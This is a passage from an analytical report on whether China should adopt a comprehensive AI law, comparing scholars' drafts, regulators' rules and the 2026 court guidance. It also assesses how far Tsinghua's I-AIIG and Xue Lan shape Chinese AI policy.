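Zhou Guangquan, dean of Tsinghua's law school, has been more explicit. He is also vice chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), Zhou told a forum in Beijing that the legislature recognised the need to regulate AI but saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law. He was also reluctant to follow the EU in basing a law on levels of risk. His view carries more weight than another scholar's because his committee works on legislation.

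Yao Xu of Fudan University in Shanghai gives the fullest argument against a comprehensive law. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao says that lawmakers usually have about ten years to understand a new technology, but AI moves too quickly for this. Yao argues that China already has rules that regulators can adjust in small, fast steps, and that an all-encompassing law would be "by no means the best path".

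Yao bases the warning on what happened with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Many countries copied it, spending three or four years writing their own versions. By the time these took effect, the EU was already reconsidering the original, and the other countries had little room to adjust. This is a good argument against copying a foreign statute in a hurry, but it is less persuasive against a Chinese law based on several years of Chinese rules, which is what the drafters say they want. Yao is more open to European ideas than Zhou Guangquan and thinks the EU's risk levels are worth trying.

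In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and Dai Xin of Peking University recommend starting with rules for particular sectors and passing a comprehensive national AI law once conditions allow. Scholars at CASS disagree on the approach. Zhou Hui leads work on the Model Law, while Zhou Hanhua, who worked on the 2005 draft privacy law, has argued for small, quick and flexible rules that rank below a law.

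### Certainty and room to revise

Wang Yi, another CASS scholar, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that a single law would provide more certainty. In Wang's view, separate rules overlap, define the same terms differently and sometimes contradict one another. Under a single law, companies and the public would know their rights and obligations, and officials would have one standard to enforce.

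The drafting of the Interim Measures is better evidence that Chinese regulators respond to criticism than that departmental rules are easy to amend once they are in force. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from control towards innovation between the April and July texts of 2023, which supporters of separate rules can cite. But the CAC was revising a draft, and legislators can revise a draft law too.

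Self-driving cars offer better evidence. Wang and colleagues report that Beijing issued road-testing rules in December 2017, and that Shanghai issued its own two months later, with more detail on when officials could suspend a test. Three ministries turned these experiments into national rules in April 2018, then replaced them in 2021 with a simpler and more uniform version. Legislators writing a national statute in 2017 would have had little of this experience to draw on.

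Finance is a less favorable example. Automated investment advisers grew quickly under loose rules but then had problems, and by mid-2022 many banks had stopped offering them. Regulators could revise their approach, but by then the companies had built their businesses on the earlier one.

Supporters of a single law already concede much of the argument about revision. Wang Yi wants a statute that sets stable minimum requirements, with detailed rules that regulators keep updating. The Scholars' Draft would let officials change how they classify AI, and the Model Law's negative list would change periodically. These arrangements would keep a law current but reduce the certainty it offers, because a company would still have to wait for the list or the classification guide to learn what it must do.

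### Whether departmental rules have enough authority

Zhou Hui argues in the symposium that the low rank of the existing rules limits what they cover and what regulators can do with them. The modest fines support his argument, as does the lack of an explicit legal basis for the CAC's extra procedure for large models. Han adds that the rules on algorithms and generative AI cover only services because the CAC's powers don't extend further. Products such as surgical robots and self-driving cars need attention too.

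This is the strongest argument for new legislation, but it does not require a single comprehensive law, because China could instead raise the rank of particular rules. Zhi and Dai suggest doing this for algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments when the time is right. The State Council has also addressed parts of the problem through its own higher-ranking regulations. One in force since January 2024 addresses children's addiction to algorithm-driven services, and another, on data security, has covered algorithmic discrimination by large platforms since January 2025. A broad statute would be more useful for creating powers that no existing law provides, such as a permit system for AI research or fines based on revenue.

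### One regulator or several

Zhou Hui wants one lead agency, to avoid what Chinese officials call "nine dragons controlling the water", where many departments manage the same thing. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, also list unclear regulatory responsibility as one of five main problems with current AI legislation.

Companies seem to agree that there is some overlap. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reports in the symposium that they commonly struggle to tell how large-model evaluation relates to AI ethics review, and that the two partly repeat each other. Cheng gives no figures for the cost. A single assessment procedure could fix this problem even if several ministries remained involved.

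A lead agency would still need other regulators. Cheng recommends separate legislation for self-driving cars and medical AI, where questions such as who may test on public roads require specialist knowledge. Under the Model Law, other ministries would keep responsibility for their own fields and cooperate with the National AI Office. The Scholars' Draft relies on a coordination mechanism among regulators. The drafts may differ less in practice than they appear to, depending largely on whether the lead agency could overrule a ministry.

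### Permits or filing

A company developing a system to diagnose cancer would need a permit before starting development if the system were on the Model Law's negative list. Under the Scholars' Draft, it could start without a permit, but the system would probably count as critical AI because it affects patients' lives, and the company would then have extra duties. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis would benefit from a presumption of fault under either draft.

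The Scholars' Draft would therefore be lighter for most companies. In current practice, however, filing already works as approval before market entry, as Pi and colleagues found, so true notification would relax the controls on large models. The Model Law's permits would instead give such controls a proper legal basis and a deadline.

Nearly 800 models had completed filing by early 2026, according to figures that Yao cites, so the current procedure has evidently not prevented a large market from developing. But the figure doesn't measure how many products companies delayed or abandoned, and even Yao thinks it is worth discussing whether the method needs reform.

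Wang Yi proposes a compromise in which officials would examine the substance of high-risk algorithms but require only a filing after launch for ordinary ones, so that filing does not become approval in practice. Regulators would then keep monitoring, because models keep changing and a single filing soon becomes outdated. This seems more sensible than requiring permits for everything or filing for everything, but like the negative list, it requires deciding in advance which systems are high-risk, a problem that remains unsolved.

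### From the 2023 plan to the 2026 court guidance

The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included preparations to submit a draft AI law to the legislature's Standing Committee, and its 2024 plan did too. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan mentioned only projects on the "healthy development" of AI, vaguer wording that Wang and colleagues interpret as a deliberate way to keep options open. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer named an AI law and referred instead to legislative work on AI's healthy development, which matched Zhou Guangquan's lack of urgency that April.

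The legislature took a smaller step in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law. Since January 2026, the law has included an article that commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article gives companies no detailed duties, but it may still matter for departmental rules. Those rules need a basis in higher law, and ministries can now cite a full law that mentions AI supervision directly.

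Official language on AI legislation became more active in 2026. Sun wrote in June that China had committed to more research on AI legislation and would move forward with drafting. In November Liu Taizong, a department head at the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, said prosecutors would work with legislative and administrative bodies on legal frameworks "such as the AI law", according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). He gave no date. These remarks show that an AI law is still being pursued, but not whether it will resemble either of the scholars' drafts.

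The courts have begun to settle some of the questions the drafts address. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. Shen Weixing, who heads a separate Tsinghua institute for AI and law, explained them in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). Under the guidance, anyone who makes a digital double from a person's face or voice needs that person's authorisation. A court can order an immediate stop to a violation that is under way or about to happen, but the order must go no further than necessary. The driver, manufacturer and seller share liability for an accident involving a car with driver-assistance features.

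The guidance bases liability on fault, which Shen says will protect innovation from indiscriminate claims. A fault rule alone doesn't settle who must prove fault, and this can decide a case when the evidence is inside a company's model. The Model Law would generally shift that burden to the company, and the Scholars' Draft would do so for critical AI.

The court's action weakens the claim that China needs a comprehensive law before it can allocate responsibility for harm, because judges can already apply the Civil Code to digital doubles and car accidents. The Model Law's National AI Office and its permit requirement for developers would still need legislation, since courts cannot create either.

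## How the institute advises government, and how far it shapes the rules

Xue Lan advises the Chinese government mainly through committees that the science ministry set up. The CAC, which led the drafting of the three central rules, has its own networks of advisers. There is much less public evidence that the institute's scholars belong to those networks.

### The expert committee and its two documents

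Xue's official role in AI policy predates the institute, which Tsinghua approved in April 2020. In November 2017 the science ministry put him on a 27-member committee to advise on its AI plans and projects, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the others were senior scientists and engineers. Apart from the founding meeting, CSET found Chinese media reports of only one event that the full committee attended.

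In March 2019 the ministry created a smaller body, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, with Xue as chair, a post he still held in 2026. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists seven members, from four universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. Xue said their task was to research policy recommendations and identify areas for international cooperation.

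The committee published eight governance principles on 17 June 2019, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The eighth, agile governance, also calls for studying the dangers of more advanced AI before they arise. In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms for managing, developing, supplying and using AI, which are available in English in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* notes that the norms specify no punishment or means of enforcement.

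Xue thought the principles had worked fairly well. In June 2020 he said that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on them, though firms needed to do more about privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). Xue chaired the committee, and his assessment looks generous given that four years later his colleagues could find no ethics-review cases even from Megvii, which had a member on the committee.

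### From ethical principles to ethics rules

A news report republished by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) called the principles "the basis for future legislation". Something similar happened in research ethics. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan's (2023) study for the Carnegie Endowment, the science ministry drafted a policy on ethics in science and technology in July 2021, and the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it in March 2022. Ethics-review measures followed in 2023. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

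The early steps dealt with the committee's subject and involved its parent ministry, so Xue and the other members plausibly had some influence on them. But a shared subject doesn't show that they wrote any of the text, and by 2026 another ministry was in charge.

The link to the three central rules is weaker. The science ministry signed the Interim Measures but not the algorithm recommendation or deep synthesis provisions. It may still have commented on those two, because the CAC circulates its drafts to other ministries before publishing them. Xue's advice could have reached the CAC that way, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

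### State funding, commissions and standards

The 2024 soft-law paper by Zeng, Liang and Zhang lists national major project 2023ZD0121700, so the state supported at least some of the institute's work on domestic regulation. The science ministry (科技部) had already sought legal research of this kind in a 2022 call for AI research proposals, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, which offered about 472 million yuan (roughly 66 million US dollars) for 16 tasks, including one on legislation for trustworthy AI. The call doesn't identify the winners, so it can't show whether the institute's project came from that task.

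A grant indicates that officials wanted a subject studied, but it is weak evidence that they used the results, particularly when the results criticise existing practice, as the soft-law paper does.

The institute's Chinese website has separate sections for government and company projects, which suggests that it works for both. In *Research Focus*, the institute reports contributing to "national-level" policy research projects but doesn't name a ministry or a rule. The projects it describes there concern global governance, so they are weak evidence that it influences policy in China. The institute also studies technical standards, including those for self-driving cars, but this doesn't show that it sits on the committees that draft them.

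Liang Zheng's role is harder to establish than Xue's. CGTN (2024) lists only posts at Tsinghua for him, where he is a professor, holds a position at I-AIIG, directs a centre for AI governance and is deputy director of a centre for science and technology policy. He may also have had committee seats or private commissions, since a list of academic posts would not necessarily include them.

Xue may also advise government above the level of the ministries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, another Carnegie study, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call him an important external adviser to the State Council, but they give no example of advice from him that it adopted.

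### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Xue also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its leaders present as China's counterpart to the state AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted its launch in Paris in February 2025. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

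The association's main job is to represent China abroad, but it is also meant to advise the government. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own budget or dedicated staff, or that it was set up to test models. The British institute, by contrast, started with an annual budget of 50 million pounds and tests models itself. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads another Tsinghua centre, said the government had supported the association's creation, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department was responsible.

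They do see a possible effect on China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The official summary called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Two months earlier, the association's launch document had proposed warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe.

The Party called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, seven months before the association launched, so the association could not have influenced that decision. Its members could have done so as individuals, since several had been warning about AI risks for years. Singer and colleagues consider it an open question whether the association can change domestic policy.

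### Shaping policy or explaining it

Xue's official seats are the first evidence that the institute shapes policy. In a 2023 study, Sheehan, an outside observer, describes I-AIIG's reports as sophisticated work that drew lessons from foreign algorithm governance and made recommendations for China. He names I-AIIG and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, as the most notable think tanks contributing to the rules. He also lists Xue and Liang among the notable individual scholars.

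Others could reasonably argue that the CAC and the Party leadership choose what to regulate, and that the institute mainly supplies a theory for their decisions and suggests improvements. I-AIIG's stated mission is to study global AI governance and provide "intellectual support" for China's part in it, and many of its recent events and reports are international. Liang's April 2026 speech, for instance, explained China's existing approach to an audience of foreign scholars.

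The best test is to trace particular provisions back to the people who first pushed for them. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, did this for the algorithm recommendation and deep synthesis provisions, partly by talking to advisers who had worked on the drafts. The study never mentions I-AIIG, Xue or Liang. It credits others:

| Part of the rules | Likely source | Evidence |
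|---|---|---|
| Pay and rest for couriers | Labour sociologists and a magazine exposé of September 2020 | Advisers on the draft cited the article as the spark |
| Ban on using algorithms for unfair competition | The market regulator | The clause appeared when the regulator joined as a signatory |
| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent's research institute | State media had never used the term before Tencent's report of May 2020 |
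| The algorithm register | Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, or New York City's list of official algorithms | Liu made the earliest known public call, in 2016; an expert mentioned New York to the CAC |

The original motive for regulation came from the Party. In late 2016 the founder of ByteDance said that its news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, soon answered that algorithms made editors more necessary. Regulators then spent years trying to regain control over what such apps promoted.

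The CAC also had technical advisers before Tsinghua founded I-AIIG. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance led by CAICT to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee's members drafted a pledge and technical requirements for recommendation systems, and collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes.

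The evidence for the couriers' clause is the most convincing, because people involved in the drafting said where the idea came from. Sheehan reports no comparable testimony about I-AIIG. For "deep synthesis", dated texts show that Tencent promoted the term and that the CAC adopted it less than two years later, but Sheehan could not establish how it got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up from the wider debate.

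The 2024 study doesn't mention I-AIIG, which suggests that the institute didn't have a large role in those two rules. It could still have had a smaller one, since a single regulation can involve more than a hundred outside experts. The study also omits Zhang Linghan, of the Scholars' Draft, whom Sheehan had listed with Xue and Liang the year before. The study doesn't cover the drafting of the Interim Measures, which began when the institute was about three years old and better placed to contribute.

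The claim that legal scholars elsewhere did more is therefore only partly right. Documented evidence links Liu to the register, but equally good evidence links sociologists, journalists and a technology company to other parts of the two rules. The choice of advisers also depends on which CAC bureau writes the draft, since bureau heads often have their own contacts. Sheehan infers that the CAC's legal bureau wrote the first two rules and its cybersecurity coordination bureau wrote the draft on generative AI. The legal bureau has ties to other universities. In June 2025 it co-organised a forum with Beijing Normal University, whose law school was one of the hosts, according to BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025). Hosting a forum does not prove that an institution helped draft a rule, and this is also true of I-AIIG's events.

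### Tracing "agile governance"

Xue's committee included agile governance, the institute's favourite term, in its official principles in June 2019, ten months before Tsinghua approved I-AIIG. In March 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council listed it among the requirements in their policy on ethics in science and technology. Xue, Jia and Zhao published their paper on how to put it into practice in 2024.

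This order of events gives some support to both readings. Xue chaired the committee that used the phrase early, and the ministry behind that committee wrote the first draft of the 2022 policy, so his work could plausibly have influenced a high-level Party document. But the institute was developing an idea that the leadership had already endorsed, and the phrase does not appear in any of the three central rules, on which the CAC took the lead.

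Other shared phrases are even less useful as evidence. The Interim Measures of July 2023 call for "classified and tiered" supervision, meaning that officials should sort services by type and level of risk. Xue used the same phrase in his 2026 speech, describing it as an approach that the international community was exploring. He may have used it earlier, but a speech given three years after the Measures isn't evidence that the CAC took the phrase from him.

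The Interim Measures also provide for "inclusive and prudent" supervision. Tencent had asked governments for a "tolerant and prudent" approach in its 2020 report, probably a different translation of the same Chinese words. The wording here matches Tencent's more closely than the institute's, but matching words are not enough to prove influence.

### What confidential advice hides

Most drafting happens in private. Outside experts may offer a few comments, attend a workshop, write a commissioned report or draft part of the rule. The CAC doesn't always publish their names, although some scholars publicize their role. As a result, a scholar who talks about advising the CAC can look more influential than one who wrote a clause and kept quiet about it.

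Outsiders can't tell whether Liang helped soften the generative AI rules between April and July 2023. He publicly welcomed the final version, but he could have said the same things whether or not he had privately urged the CAC to relax the April draft. To find out, researchers would need his written comments on the draft, minutes of a meeting, or an account from an official who was there.

The institute's own publications don't fill this gap. The *Annual Reports* page on I-AIIG's English website lists only one report, which covers 2020 to 2022, before the CAC drafted the Interim Measures.

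Confidentiality can also make the scholars look more obedient than they are. An adviser who wants officials to keep listening has good reason to keep objections private while offering praise in public. In his July 2026 interview with the People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue called President Xi Jinping's vision and foresight on AI "truly remarkable". Readers can't tell from this whether he ever disagrees with official policy in private.

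Dependence on the state probably limits what the institute's scholars will criticise in public. Singer and colleagues observe that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Sheehan found unusually lively debate about AI rules, partly because the subject is new and technical. But he also found that few participants would challenge Party ideology and that no proposal contradicting Xi's stated wishes would be considered.

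The soft-law paper shows that there is still room for criticism. It had support from a state project, yet it found fault with China's existing codes and warned state agencies about misusing them. These criticisms concern how the state regulates. Researchers would take a much greater risk by questioning the control of information, which Sheehan identifies as a central goal of all three rules.
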